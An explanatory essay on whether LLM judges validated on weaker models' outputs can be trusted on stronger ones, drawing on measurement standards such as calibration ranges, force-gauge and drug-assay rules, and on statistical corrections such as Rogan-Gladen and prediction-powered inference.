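# Can an automated grader validated on weaker models be trusted on stronger ones?

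## How automated graders are validated, and on which outputs

An automated grader is a program that scores the output of an artificial intelligence model. Researchers compare models by giving them all the same set of tasks, called a benchmark, and grading their answers. A few lines of code can grade a multiple-choice test. To grade essays, legal opinions or spreadsheets, researchers increasingly use a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) with written grading instructions. They call a language model in this role a judge. The model it grades is the evaluated model.

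Evaluators use automated graders mostly to save money and time. RAND, an American research organisation, says the high cost and slow speed of expert human grading limit testing at scale. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which links public AI institutes, adds that automated grading makes it easier to treat different models consistently. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 3,334 conference papers on text generation and found LLM judges in fewer than 1% of papers from before 2023 and in 46% of those from 2025. Human evaluation had fallen to 43% by 2025.

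An automated grader makes mistakes, so careful users first check its verdicts against ones they have reason to trust. They can only do this on outputs that already exist. They then use the grader on newer models, some of them much better, while still relying on the accuracy figure from the original check.

### The forms of grading

The simplest automated graders read a question and an answer and mark the answer correct or incorrect. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions about statutes, uses a grader of this kind.

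Rubric grading divides the assessment of an output into many small judgments. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind benchmark of 200 professional tasks with an average of 71 criteria each. In one sample task, the model must produce a finished workbook from two charts of staff departures, some staffing rules and a company template, and the rubric has 90 criteria. Experts wrote the criteria, stated the expected value or property in each, and weighted them from 1 to 5. The grader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, opens the submitted files, looks at the rendered pages, runs code to inspect details such as spreadsheet formulas, and passes or fails every criterion. The task score is the weighted share of criteria passed. The grader never sees the input files, so it checks the work against the rubric without redoing the task.

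A grader can also choose between two answers to the same question. AlpacaEval, a popular test of this type, compares each evaluated model with one fixed reference model and reports how often the evaluated model wins. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) points out that if the reference model is far stronger than two evaluated models, both lose almost every comparison and the win rates cannot separate them. Other graders rank a whole list of answers, and some return an explanation or suggestions along with the verdict (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025, *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*).

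### Where the reference verdicts come from

Validating a grader requires a sample of outputs, each with a reference verdict that counts as correct. That verdict can come from experts, an answer key or a formal check. *SciIntBench* (2026), a benchmark on research integrity, did this with some care. Three people independently labelled 1,000 model responses, 200 from each of five ways of framing the request, using the same decision rules as the automated judges. The majority label became the reference. Pairs of annotators agreed on 90.5% to 93.2% of responses.

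Yang and colleagues counted 679 papers that used language-model judges, only 254 of which explicitly compared the judge's verdicts with human ones. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that 13 of 49 healthcare studies used no human experts to validate the judge, and another 21 used one to four.

Measured agreement can also depend heavily on which expert verdict is used as the reference. Across 13 studies in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), judges agreed with experts on 66% to 96% of cases, with a median of 83%. One judge reached 83% when matching any single expert was enough, but 51% when compared with the majority of the experts. Where experts disagree, low agreement may not reflect a flaw in the grader. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a grader choosing the better of two research reports agreed with individual experts 68%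 of the time, while two experts agreed with each other only 58% of the time. Both figures are imprecise because the study used just ten pairs of reports.

Chehbouni and colleagues take this concern further, using the example of SummEval, a widely used collection of human ratings of summaries. The original annotators rated five summaries side by side on a scale of 1 to 5. Later researchers validated judges against those ratings but gave the judges different scales and, in one case, no definition of "fluency", the quality being assessed. It is therefore unclear what close agreement between the judges and the humans shows.

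### Agreement, sensitivity, specificity

Suppose the reference verdicts are sound, as they seem to be for MKA, where the experts agreed with one another 99.8% of the time. The grader's performance then fits in a table of four counts. Scaled to 1,000 criteria, the weighted error rates that Singh and colleagues report come to this:

| | Experts pass | Experts fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 644 | 24 | 668 |
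| Grader rejects | 14 | 318 | 332 |
| Total | 658 | 342 | 1,000 |

Agreement is the share of cases where grader and experts give the same verdict: 644 plus 318 out of 1,000, or 96.2%. Sensitivity is the chance that the grader accepts a correct output, here 644 out of 658, about 98%. Specificity is the chance that it rejects an incorrect one, 318 out of 342, about 93%. Youden's J combines the two:

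J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts don't depend on the output, whatever share of outputs it accepts. For MKA, J is about 0.91.

Agreement, the figure people quote, depends on the mix of right and wrong outputs in the sample, and this matters a great deal once models improve. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) studies whether language models write sound prediction code for fields such as child welfare and health care. Its grader, Claude Opus 4.8, had to decide, among other things, whether a model's explanation described its own code accurately. On child-welfare responses from an older set of Anthropic models, the grader matched an author's labels on 86 of 90. On five newer models, agreement rose slightly, to 102 of 105, even though the grader missed all three explanations that the author had labeled inaccurate.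 It had marked all 105 as accurate, so its sensitivity was 100%, while its specificity and Youden's J were both zero.

Three errors are too few to estimate specificity precisely, and the same grader rejected some explanations in a separate sample of 45 harder cases, so these results don't show that it had lost all ability to spot a bad explanation. But the example does show that the better the evaluated model, the fewer wrong outputs a random sample contains, and the less evidence the sample provides about whether the grader would catch one.

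A hypothetical extension of the MKA table shows that agreement can stay high even when a grader misses many more errors. Suppose a stronger model satisfies 95% of the criteria, and its few remaining errors are so subtle that the grader catches only half of them. If sensitivity stays the same, agreement is 95.5%, close to the original 96.2%, but J falls from 0.91 to 0.48.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a grader judges outputs one at a time, the measured difference between two models equals the true difference multiplied by J. A true gap of 10 points shows up as about 9 if J is 0.91, and as about 5 if J is 0.48. This holds only if the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on both models, an assumption that is less secure for stronger models. The paper also gives a case in which agreement and J favour different graders. Of 1,000 outputs,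 8.3% broke a safety rule. One grader caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged 15% of the harmless outputs; the other caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. The second grader had higher agreement (90% to 85%), but the first had a higher J (0.61 to 0.49) and is better for telling a safer model from a less safe one.

Many validation statements report Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for matches expected by chance. Collot and colleagues object that kappa, like plain agreement, shifts with the mix of right and wrong outputs. This objection to plain agreement mostly doesn't apply when the grader chooses between two answers, because such comparisons produce balanced labels by design.

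### The calibrated range

A grader can be calibrated the way an engineer calibrates a thermometer, by comparing its outputs with known values to measure its errors. For a grader, the known values are reference verdicts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the word this way, estimating a judge's sensitivity and specificity from a human-labelled "calibration set". Machine-learning researchers often use calibration to mean that a model's stated confidence matches its success rate, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it claims to be 80% sure. A grader that returns only verdicts has no stated confidence to assess, but its error rates still need to be measured against reference verdicts.

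A grader's calibrated range is the kinds of task and output on which someone has measured its accuracy. Assuming the same accuracy elsewhere is extrapolation. The assumption may hold, but the original figure is not direct evidence that it will, and sometimes it does not. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* covers a study in which Claude Opus 4.6 matched human annotators well when checking medical concepts (a kappa of 0.78) but badly when the concepts had been slightly altered (0.24). Xu and colleagues found a different kind of gap in AlpacaEval, which its developers had validated by comparing its ranking of models with a ranking from human votes. The two rankings correlated at 0.87, where 1 is identical order, over a broad spread of models, which made the comparisons easier. The correlation was only 0.20 among the harder comparisons, between models less than two points apart, which is about the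 size of improvement that recent papers report with this test.

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats the two parts of a grader's input, the task and the response, as separate distributions in its experiments. A grader can therefore leave its calibrated range because the tasks get harder or because a stronger model answers the same tasks. Trusting a grader on stronger models depends on how it handles the second shift, which is easier to overlook. Someone who writes harder tasks knows that something has changed, but when someone runs a new model on an old benchmark, the tasks, rubric and grader stay the same, so the grader's published accuracy still appears to apply.

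The responses may still differ in ways that affect the grader's errors. In MKA, most false rejections occurred because the grader required a particular wording or structure where experts accepted an equivalent, or because it inspected the code of an interactive page without running it. False acceptances came mainly from leniency in borderline cases, such as giving credit for a value that the model had mentioned but not committed to. How often either error occurs depends on how a model writes and builds its files. A stronger model that finds more unexpected but valid solutions could be falsely rejected more often, and if it makes fewer blatant mistakes, a larger share of its remaining mistakes could be borderline. Neither effect is certain, but the table of counts doesn't rule them out.

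### One validation statement, read closely

According to the summary of the MKA paper, the grader "agrees with human domain experts on 96.2% of criterion judgments". The study behind this figure was more thorough than most. For each of 50 of the 200 tasks, the researchers gave three experts one finished piece of work without telling them which model had produced it. The experts marked every selected criterion and gave a written reason for each mark, and the grader marked each piece three times.

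Which models produced the 50 pieces? Singh and colleagues write only that they came from "the frontier models". Presumably these are the four that the benchmark evaluates: Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6 Astra. Shared out evenly, that would be a dozen pieces per model, but they do not give the split. Nor do they report how accurate each model was on the expert-marked pieces, or how the grader's errors divided between them. The experts' overall pass rate of 65.8% does not fill the gap. It pools all the models, and it describes a selected sample, since the researchers kept only criteria with weights of 3 to 5 and trimmed redundant passing checks from high-scoring tasks. (They do warn that the 96.2% may not carry over exactly to minor formatting checks.)

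The omission probably does little harm when comparing those four models. Their overall scores lie between 69.3% and 73.3%, so the grader is unlikely to be well inside the range it was validated on for one model and far outside it for another. The omission matters more for a later model that scores 90%. Such models will presumably appear on MKA's public leaderboard, and readers will have no way to tell how far their outputs differ from the ones the experts marked.

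Some papers do report the missing information. *Beyond Case Law* names the model whose answers its human raters checked, GPT-4o, and gives all four counts of the confusion matrix. The raters accepted 72% of the answers and the grader accepted 62%, with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 97%. Anyone who later applies that grader to a model with 95% correct answers can see that they are extrapolating from GPT-4o's 72%. *OCTAVE* (2026), a benchmark in which models build browser games, compares human and grader pass rates separately for eight systems. Its grader agreed with people on only 62% of requirements and passed 47%, while people passed 76%. But readers can check whether the grader's strictness varies between systems, which the much better MKA figure does not allow. Collot and colleagues argue that a good validation set must include responses from several models, because a grader's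 biases can be specific to a model.

Anyone who keeps using a grader as models improve therefore needs to know whether its accuracy on earlier models carries over to stronger ones, how to detect the problem if it doesn't, and how often experts or another source of reference verdicts must grade a fresh sample. High agreement with the reference verdicts is not enough to rule out a problem, because agreement can stay high while the grader misses most of what it should catch.

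## What measurement standards say about readings outside the calibrated range

Laboratories faced this problem with physical instruments long before anyone graded text by machine. A force gauge or a blood test is known to be accurate only over the range of values that someone has checked, so every field that uses such instruments has had to decide how to handle samples outside that range.

### What a calibration covers

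JCGM, a joint committee of eight international organisations, maintains the International Vocabulary of Metrology, the source of terms for the science of measurement. It defines calibration as a two-step operation performed "under specified conditions". First, the laboratory measures objects whose values it already knows, called measurement standards, and records what the instrument indicates for each. It then uses the record to work out how to convert an indication into a result. Comparing a grader's verdicts with reference verdicts corresponds to the first step. Correcting a benchmark score for the error rates found that way would correspond to the second.

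JCGM defines an instrument's measuring interval as the set of values it can measure with a specified uncertainty under defined conditions. The interval therefore depends on how much error the user can tolerate, which is why AlpacaEval could rank models that differed widely in ability but did badly with models of similar ability.

The vocabulary also defines an influence quantity, which doesn't affect the quantity being measured but does affect the relation between the indication and the result. When a machinist measures a steel rod with a micrometer, the micrometer's temperature is an influence quantity because warming the tool changes the reading but not the rod. The rod's own temperature isn't an influence quantity here, because it changes the length being measured. The vocabulary's third edition, which OIML (the International Organization of Legal Metrology) also publishes, notes that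 a rod at 23 °C has a different length from the same rod at 20 °C.

ISO/IEC 17025:2017, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires a laboratory to validate any method it has designed itself and any standard method it uses outside the method's intended scope. The validation must be as extensive as the application needs, and can establish the method's measurement range, accuracy, linearity and robustness against outside influences. The requirement applies even if nobody has shown that the method fails outside its intended scope. Applied to graders, the same rule would require anyone who uses an old accuracy figure for a new kind of output to show that the figure still holds.

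### A straight line used too far

A small example shows why laboratories are so strict. Suppose a laboratory checks an instrument against five standards with true values of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, and fits a straight line to the readings. Individual readings scatter around the line with a standard deviation, s, of 1. The standard error of the line at a value x, which is roughly how far chance may have shifted it there, is

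SE(x) = s × √(1/n + (x − x̄)²/Sxx)

Here n is the number of standards (5), x̄ is their mean (50), and Sxx is the sum of their squared distances from the mean (6,250). At 100, the highest standard, the standard error is √(0.2 + 0.4), or 0.77. At 200, it is √(0.2 + 3.6), or 1.95. The formula therefore gives a larger uncertainty for the line outside the calibrated range, but the increase is modest.

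It is also conditional on the response being straight. Suppose the instrument's true response is x − 0.001x², which bends slightly. The best straight line through the five standards is then 1.25 + 0.9x, leaving scatter aside, and it compares with the true response like this:

| True value | True response | Fitted line | Miss | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.77 |
| 25 | 24.375 | 23.75 | 0.625 | 0.55 |
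| 50 | 47.5 | 46.25 | 1.25 | 0.45 |
| 75 | 69.375 | 68.75 | 0.625 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 90 | 91.25 | 1.25 | 0.77 |
| 200 | 160 | 181.25 | 21.25 | 1.95 |

The line is off by at most 1.25 at the standards, which is about the size of the scatter, so the laboratory could easily overlook the bend. At 200 it is off by 21.25, eleven times the standard error. Using the line to convert readings back into values would give 98.6 for a true value of 100 and 176 for a true value of 200.

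Taking ten times as many readings at the same five standards would cut the standard error at 200 to 0.62 but leave the miss at 21.25. Likewise, if experts mark another thousand outputs from last year's models, the confidence interval around the grader's accuracy on those models will narrow, but it will still contain no information about next year's model.

Much of the recent statistical work on benchmarks concerns the last column of the table. Using 22 language models and three benchmarks, report AI 800-3 from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, shows how a class of regression models can estimate the uncertainty of benchmark results more precisely. Those benchmarks have fixed answers, so judge errors hardly affect the results. For a benchmark that relies on a judge, a better standard error would help, but it wouldn't reveal the kind of miss shown in the bottom row.

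### How four fields handle a sample beyond the range

The bend in the example also occurs in real force gauges. According to ASTM's *Standard Practices for Calibration and Verification for Force-Measuring Instruments* (2018), known as E74, the elastic part of a gauge changes shape under load, so its response curves gradually over the whole range. A calibration therefore takes at least 30 applications of force, at ten or more different forces, if possible with one in every tenth of the range. The laboratory then fits a curve to the results. The curve can be evaluated at any force, but the standard limits the range over which the laboratory can use it. The calibration firm Morehouse, in *ASTM E74 Calibration Procedure Simplified*, quotes the 2013 edition's rule that the range "shall not include forces outside the range of forces applied during the calibration".

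E74 does offer a way to measure very large forces. The largest machine in the United States that applies force with weights, at NIST, stops at 4.4 meganewtons, the weight of about 450 tonnes. To go higher, a laboratory may load several calibrated gauges in parallel, so that each carries part of the total, and combine the gauges' errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. This works because forces are known to add.

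Drug laboratories can usually bring a sample within the instrument's range. If a method for measuring a drug in blood plasma has an upper limit of quantification of 100 nanograms per millilitre and a patient's sample holds about 400, the analyst dilutes it tenfold with drug-free plasma, reads 40 and multiplies by ten. This assumes that concentration is the only thing affecting the reading that dilution changes. ICH M10, the international guideline for these methods, requires laboratories to test that assumption. The consultancy ProPharma, in *Understanding ICH M10*, lists "dilution integrity" as an element of full validation, separate from accuracy and range.

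For the test, the laboratory prepares control samples at a known concentration above the limit and then dilutes them. According to a summary by Bioanalysis Zone (2023), the controls in each batch must cover the dilution factors applied to the real samples, and their concentration must exceed that of the samples or at least the upper limit. The question-and-answer document to EMA's *ICH guideline M10 on bioanalytical method validation and study sample analysis* allows a laboratory that is short of the right plasma to dilute with a similar one, if the result is still accurate and precise and nothing in the substitute interferes.

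Hospital laboratories work in much the same way. US federal rules define a test's reportable range as the span of results over which the laboratory can establish or verify that the test system is accurate, and laboratories check it with samples near the bottom, middle and top. When a patient's result is above the range, the laboratory dilutes the sample and reruns it if the test allows that. Otherwise, it reports the result only as "greater than" the limit. Evaluators of AI models could likewise report on a leaderboard that a model scores above the highest level at which anyone has checked the grader, instead of printing a score such as 94.3%.

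Very high temperatures are the one case here in which laboratories extrapolate as a matter of course. The International Temperature Scale of 1990 (ITS-90) rests on fixed points such as the freezing points of pure metals, and the highest of them is copper's, at 1,084.62 °C. Furnaces and lamp filaments get far hotter. Above the freezing point of silver, the scale therefore uses Planck's law, which gives the brightness of an ideal glowing body at each wavelength. A technician compares the brightness L of the hot object with that of a body at the freezing point of copper (or silver, or gold) and solves for the temperature T:

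L(T) / L(Tₓ) = (exp(c₂/λTₓ) − 1) / (exp(c₂/λT) − 1)

Tₓ is the temperature of the fixed point, λ is the wavelength and c₂ is a constant, 0.014388 metre-kelvins. In red light of 650 nanometres, an object at 2,500 kelvins is about 1,700 times as bright as one at copper's freezing point of 1,358 kelvins. The law also implies that errors grow roughly with the square of the temperature, so an error of 0.1 kelvin at the copper point becomes about 0.34 kelvin at 2,500. Physicists have been testing Planck's law since 1900 in many ways that don't depend on this scale, whereas the laboratory with five standards had only a line that happened to fit.

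In these fields, a number isn't accepted just because the calibration curve can produce it. An evaluator could take three rules from them: stay within the calibrated range, bring the sample back into it, or extrapolate using a law that others have tested independently.

### Where a grader differs from an instrument

Most verdicts aren't measurements in the strict sense. The correctness of an answer is closest to a nominal property, which *An outline for a vocabulary of nominal properties and examinations* (2010) describes as one that can be compared for identity but has no magnitude. The colour of a paint sample is a standard example. The third edition of the International Vocabulary of Metrology excludes such properties from measurement. Marks from 1 to 5 are ordinal, like a patient's rating of pain. They can be ranked, but the step from 2 to 3 need not equal the step from 4 to 5, so their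 average is hard to interpret. The share of outputs that a grader accepts is closer to a measurement, because it comes from counting, which the vocabulary does recognise.

This part of the gap may be closing. The draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), which went to a vote between April and July 2026, has a new chapter on nominal properties, with entries for "examination calibration" and "examination uncertainty". The chapter draws mainly on *Vocabulary on nominal property, examination, and related concepts for clinical laboratory sciences* by Nordin, Dybkaer and colleagues (2018), which covers terms that laboratories need when they identify bacteria or blood groups.

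A more serious difference is that a thermometer goes out of range when the quantity it measures, temperature, gets too high, whereas a correct answer from a stronger model is still just correct. The stronger model gives correct answers more often, and its remaining mistakes may be better hidden or of another kind. For a grader that accepts or rejects, the evaluated model's capability is therefore an influence on the reading, like the micrometer's temperature, rather than the quantity being measured. (A grader that awards marks for quality is closer to the thermometer, since a better model does push the marks towards the top of the scale.) The nearest rule in E74 is the one on how the force is applied, not the one on the largest force. ASTM restricts the standard to static loads and warns against assuming that a calibration holds for rapidly changing ones, so a gauge can be outside its calibration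 even at a force in the middle of its range.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows how strong such an influence can be. It includes a comparison of two language models on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style benchmark. Gemma 3 answered 73.8% correctly and Qwen 2.5 answered 73.5%, but two judges each gave Qwen 2.5 a false lead of about four points. Mistral Large put Gemma 3 at 77.6% and Qwen 2.5 at 82.2%, while Gemma 4 31B put them at 71.0% and 74.9%. Correcting Mistral Large's figures with one calibration shared by both models increased the false lead from 4.6 points to 8.9. Since the two models were almost equally accurate, some other feature of their answers must have moved the readings. Validating a grader on "strong models" in general may therefore not be enough for a particular strong model.

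Model outputs also have no single scale. They vary in subject, length, format, kind of mistake and how visible the mistake is. A laboratory that has tested forces of 50 and 75 has good reason to trust its curve at 60, because forces lie on a line. A legal memo from a middling model isn't between a weak model's spreadsheet and a strong model's proof in any useful sense, so even interpolation needs an argument when the instrument is a grader. E74 has a class for instruments that don't suit a calibration curve, usually ones with a dial, and these may be used only at the exact forces tested. A grader is more like these instruments than like a modern load cell, because its calibrated range is closer to a list of tested cases than to an interval.

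No established equivalent of Planck's law gives a grader's error as a function of the evaluated model's strength. Evaluators could plot a grader's accuracy against some measure of capability and extend the trend, which would be better than assuming no change. But like the fitted line in the example, a trend through a handful of models has no theory to explain why it should stay straight. Under E74, a gauge's response curve can also be treated as stable unless an overload or similar damage changes it, whereas a company can replace the language model behind a grader overnight.

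Graders seem to need the rules of metrology more than laboratory instruments do, because evaluators lack the physical regularities that let a laboratory interpolate, dilute or extrapolate. But a flat ban on extrapolation, like the one for force gauges, would rule out automated grading of every new model until experts had marked a sample of its outputs, and new models are the ones people most want to test. ISO/IEC 17025 takes a more practical approach. It calls for a new validation when the scope changes, but the extent of that validation depends on the use, so a casual comparison of two chatbots needs much less than a decision about whether a model is safe to release.

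### Metrology in current guidance on graders

Official guidance on AI evaluation has begun to use measurement terms. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft, AI 800-2, and called automated benchmark evaluations "a common measurement instrument". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026) builds on that draft and tells evaluators to check a grader's "bias and calibration", validate it against humans on a representative sample, and use the same grader for all the models they compare.

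Using the same grader is sensible, but it doesn't by itself make the comparison fair. Mistral Large graded both Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 and still favoured one of them. The requirement for a representative sample matters more, but the network doesn't specify which models' outputs the sample should represent, and outputs that were representative in July may not be by December. The guidance recommends periodic human review alongside automated grading, but it sets no limit on the models or outputs a validation covers, whereas a force laboratory's certificate would have to state the range it covers.

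Some researchers have taken the second step of calibration and converted judge scores into expected human scores. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026), the ratio between the two stayed stable for most metrics, so a simple correction factor could be enough. A straight-line correction had good support in the retail domain, where human and judge scores correlated above 0.9 for both judges, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. The researchers still advise fitting it separately for each domain and metric. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) examines whether a correction to a judge's stated confidence carries over from one task to another. Both papers concern changes of subject matter, and whether a correction carries over between subjects may not predict whether it holds for a stronger model.

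The minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) record that its working group on uncertainty held a workshop on AI in November 2025. Afterwards, the group thought that metrology and AI need shared terms and that uncertainty matters when an AI system classifies things. These conclusions fall well short of a rule about readings outside the calibrated range.

### What could play the part of dilution

Splitting a long output into steps is the most promising counterpart. A grader that can't reliably judge a forty-page analysis as a whole may be able to check a single calculation or citation from it, if someone has validated the grader on that kind of item. NIST (2026) is developing a similar method called measurement probes. A probe isolates each claim in an AI system's output and checks it against the cited source, using a language-model judge with a strict rubric.

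As with dilution, the procedure would need its own validation, starting with how the grades for the pieces are combined. Suppose a derivation has 50 steps and is correct only if every step is. Suppose also that the grader accepts 98% of correct steps and rejects 93% of incorrect ones, the rates reported for the MKA grader's criteria, and that its errors are independent. It would accept every step of a correct derivation only 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). It would reject a derivation with one bad step 97% of the time, but largely because it rejects most derivations anyway. Youden's J would fall from 0.91 for a single step to about 0.34 for the whole derivation. Dilution has a milder form of this problem, since multiplying a reading by ten also multiplies any error in it by ten. Real errors wouldn't be fully independent, which could make the result better or worse, so evaluators would have to measure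 accuracy on whole outputs and not just calculate it from the steps.

Splitting can also hide the mistake the grader was supposed to find. Each page of a report may be sound on its own while page 30 relies on an assumption that page 4 ruled out. An omission doesn't appear in any of the pieces. If such mistakes make up a larger share of a stronger model's errors, splitting would work worst on the models where evaluators need it most.

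Smaller judgments also aren't always easier. RAND compared several ways of organising automated grading and found that breaking up the grading criteria consistently did worse than giving the grader a single rubric. The single rubric cut the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points relative to non-expert human graders. RAND split the criteria but left the output whole, so the result doesn't transfer directly, and MKA's grader does well with dozens of separate criteria per task. Still, RAND's result means nobody should assume splitting helps without testing it.

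The test could follow the drug laboratories' rules for controls. Evaluators would take outputs whose correct verdicts they already know, at least as long and as difficult as those they mean to grade. They would split these outputs, grade the pieces and check whether the combined verdict is right. They would also need to cover the full range of splitting, from a few large pieces to hundreds of small ones. The controls are hard to get. A chemist makes a control above the range by weighing out more of the drug, and so knows its true concentration in advance. An evaluator can do something similar in subjects with a formal check, such as mathematics, where a computer can verify a proof from a model of any strength. Elsewhere, an evaluator can plant an error in a strong model's output, but this tests the grader only on mistakes somebody thought to plant.

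## Statistical theory: when a correction measured on one model holds for another

For a grader that accepts or rejects outputs, a short formula is enough for the second step of calibration, which turns the grader's raw reading into a corrected result. Statisticians have worked out what must be true for the formula to work on a model other than the one whose outputs were labeled.

### From the raw score back to the accuracy

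The raw score, p, is the share of a model's outputs that the grader accepts. It includes correct outputs that the grader recognised and incorrect ones that it let through, so on average

p = accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − specificity)

The MKA grader's two kinds of error nearly cancel, but how well they cancel depends on the model's accuracy. Lee and colleagues' *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the example of a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. This grader overstates the accuracy of any model below 75% and understates that of any model above 75%. If a model improved from 40% to 80%, its raw score would rise only from 54% to 78%.

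Collecting the terms that contain accuracy gives p = J × accuracy + (1 − specificity), where J is Youden's J. Solving for accuracy gives

accuracy = (p + specificity − 1) / J

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. To use it, an evaluator has experts label a sample of outputs, estimates the grader's sensitivity and specificity from those labels, and puts the estimates into the formula.

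The estimates contain sampling error, and dividing by J magnifies it. Suppose the experts label 100 correct and 100 incorrect outputs for the grader just described, and the model's true accuracy is 67%. By the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use, the 95% confidence interval is about 16 points wide, no matter how many more outputs the grader scores. Labelling 200 random outputs and ignoring the grader would give an interval of about 13 points. For a grader of this quality, the correction therefore saves no labels on a single model (the next section covers the general limit). It does save labels if evaluators can label outputs once and reuse the estimates for many models.

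### What reuse assumes

A correction measured on one model can be reused on others if the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on all of them, an assumption called calibration invariance. Lee and colleagues show that, under this assumption, the Rogan-Gladen correction stays unbiased even when the share of correct answers differs greatly between the labelled set and the new outputs, provided the grader's error rates are known or estimated from a large sample. In their simulation, true accuracy was 50% on the test set and ranged from 25% to 75% on the labelled set. The Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed close to 50%, while the alternative estimates moved away from it.

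This result is useful because stronger models get more answers right, and a correction that failed for that reason alone would be worthless here. But the simulated grader was designed to have the same error rates on both sets, so the simulation confirms the algebra and is no evidence about real graders. Lee and colleagues defend the assumption of equal error rates by arguing that evaluators normally use the same judge and prompt throughout. They acknowledge that it can fail if response length, style or prompt type affects the judge differently in the two sets.

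Hiding the model's identity from the grader doesn't help either. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, point out that a judge's errors can depend on features of the work, such as its length, and that different models produce different work. They cite an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-browsing attempts labelled by experts. Three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes in the shortest third of attempts, but only 18% to 48% in the longest group. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun the analysis, and they don't claim that length itself caused the drop. Still, a judge with this pattern of errors would miss a larger share of the successes of a model that tends to work in longer sequences than of one that works in short ones.

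### The same agreement, very different error rates

An invented example shows how badly a reused correction can go wrong. The same grader scores both models but has different error rates on each.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Agreement | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Youden's J | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Raw score | 0.48 | 0.88 |
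| Corrected with the weak model's rates | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| Corrected with the model's own rates | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Suppose experts have labelled only the weak model's outputs. The evaluators then correct the strong model's raw score of 0.88 using the grader's error rates on the weak model, which gives (0.88 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70 = 0.97. The strong model's true accuracy is 0.80, so the correction increases the overestimate from 8 points to 17. If the evaluators did ask experts to check the strong model but looked only at agreement, they would find the same 84% as before and probably conclude that nothing had changed.

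Ameur and colleagues derive the exact error of a correction carried over in this way, for large samples:

error = [accuracy × change in sensitivity − (1 − accuracy) × change in specificity] / J

The accuracy is the new model's, J is the old model's, and the changes are from the old model to the new one. In the example, the error is (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.40) / 0.70 = 0.17. The small rise in sensitivity accounts for a third of this error because it applies to the 80% of outputs that are correct. If sensitivity and specificity both fall, their effects partly cancel.

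The formula also shows that a loss of specificity distorts the overall score less as models improve. If the strong model had been 95% accurate, with sensitivity still at 0.90, the same fall in specificity would have added only 3 points to its score. But its failure rate would have appeared to be about 2% instead of 5%. That error might be acceptable when comparing overall scores, but probably not when deciding whether the model is safe to release.

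Release decisions often depend on whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit, and *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) develops a test for this. The test converts the limit into the share of outputs that the grader should reject, with a margin for uncertainty in the grader's estimated error rates. Using the error rates measured on the weak model, the grader should reject 17% of outputs from a model that fails exactly 10% of the time. It rejects only 12% of the strong model's outputs, so with enough data the test would certify that the strong model fails less than 10% of the time, when it actually fails 20% of the time. The margin doesn't prevent this mistake because it covers only chance error in the labelled sample, not a change in the grader's error rates between models.

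### Labels on the evaluated model's own outputs

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, doesn't need error rates from another model. Evaluators grade all of the new model's outputs automatically and have experts label a random sample of them. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, developed a refined version, which for an accuracy takes this form:

estimate = accuracy in the labelled sample + λ × (raw score on all outputs − raw score on the labelled sample)

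Suppose experts label 200 of the strong model's outputs and find 82% correct. The grader accepted 90% of those 200 but only 88% of all outputs, which suggests that the labelled sample was a little easier than average and the estimate should come down. The tuning parameter λ sets how much of this 2-point difference to subtract. At λ = 0 the method ignores the grader, and at λ = 1 it is the original PPI, which would give 80%. PPI++ chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise. When there are very many unlabelled outputs, that value is about accuracy × (1 − accuracy) × J / [p × (1 − p)], or 0.53 here, and the estimate is about 81%.

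The grader's low specificity on the strong model doesn't bias this estimate, because it inflates both raw scores equally, apart from random variation, and only their difference enters the formula. A poor grader makes λ smaller, so the automatic grading improves the estimate less. According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, choosing λ this way is essentially never worse than using the labels alone.

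Prediction-powered inference (PPI) requires the labelled and unlabelled outputs to come from the same distribution, and *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) lists this among the method's core assumptions. Expert labels on an older, weaker model's outputs don't meet this requirement, so every new model needs its own labels.

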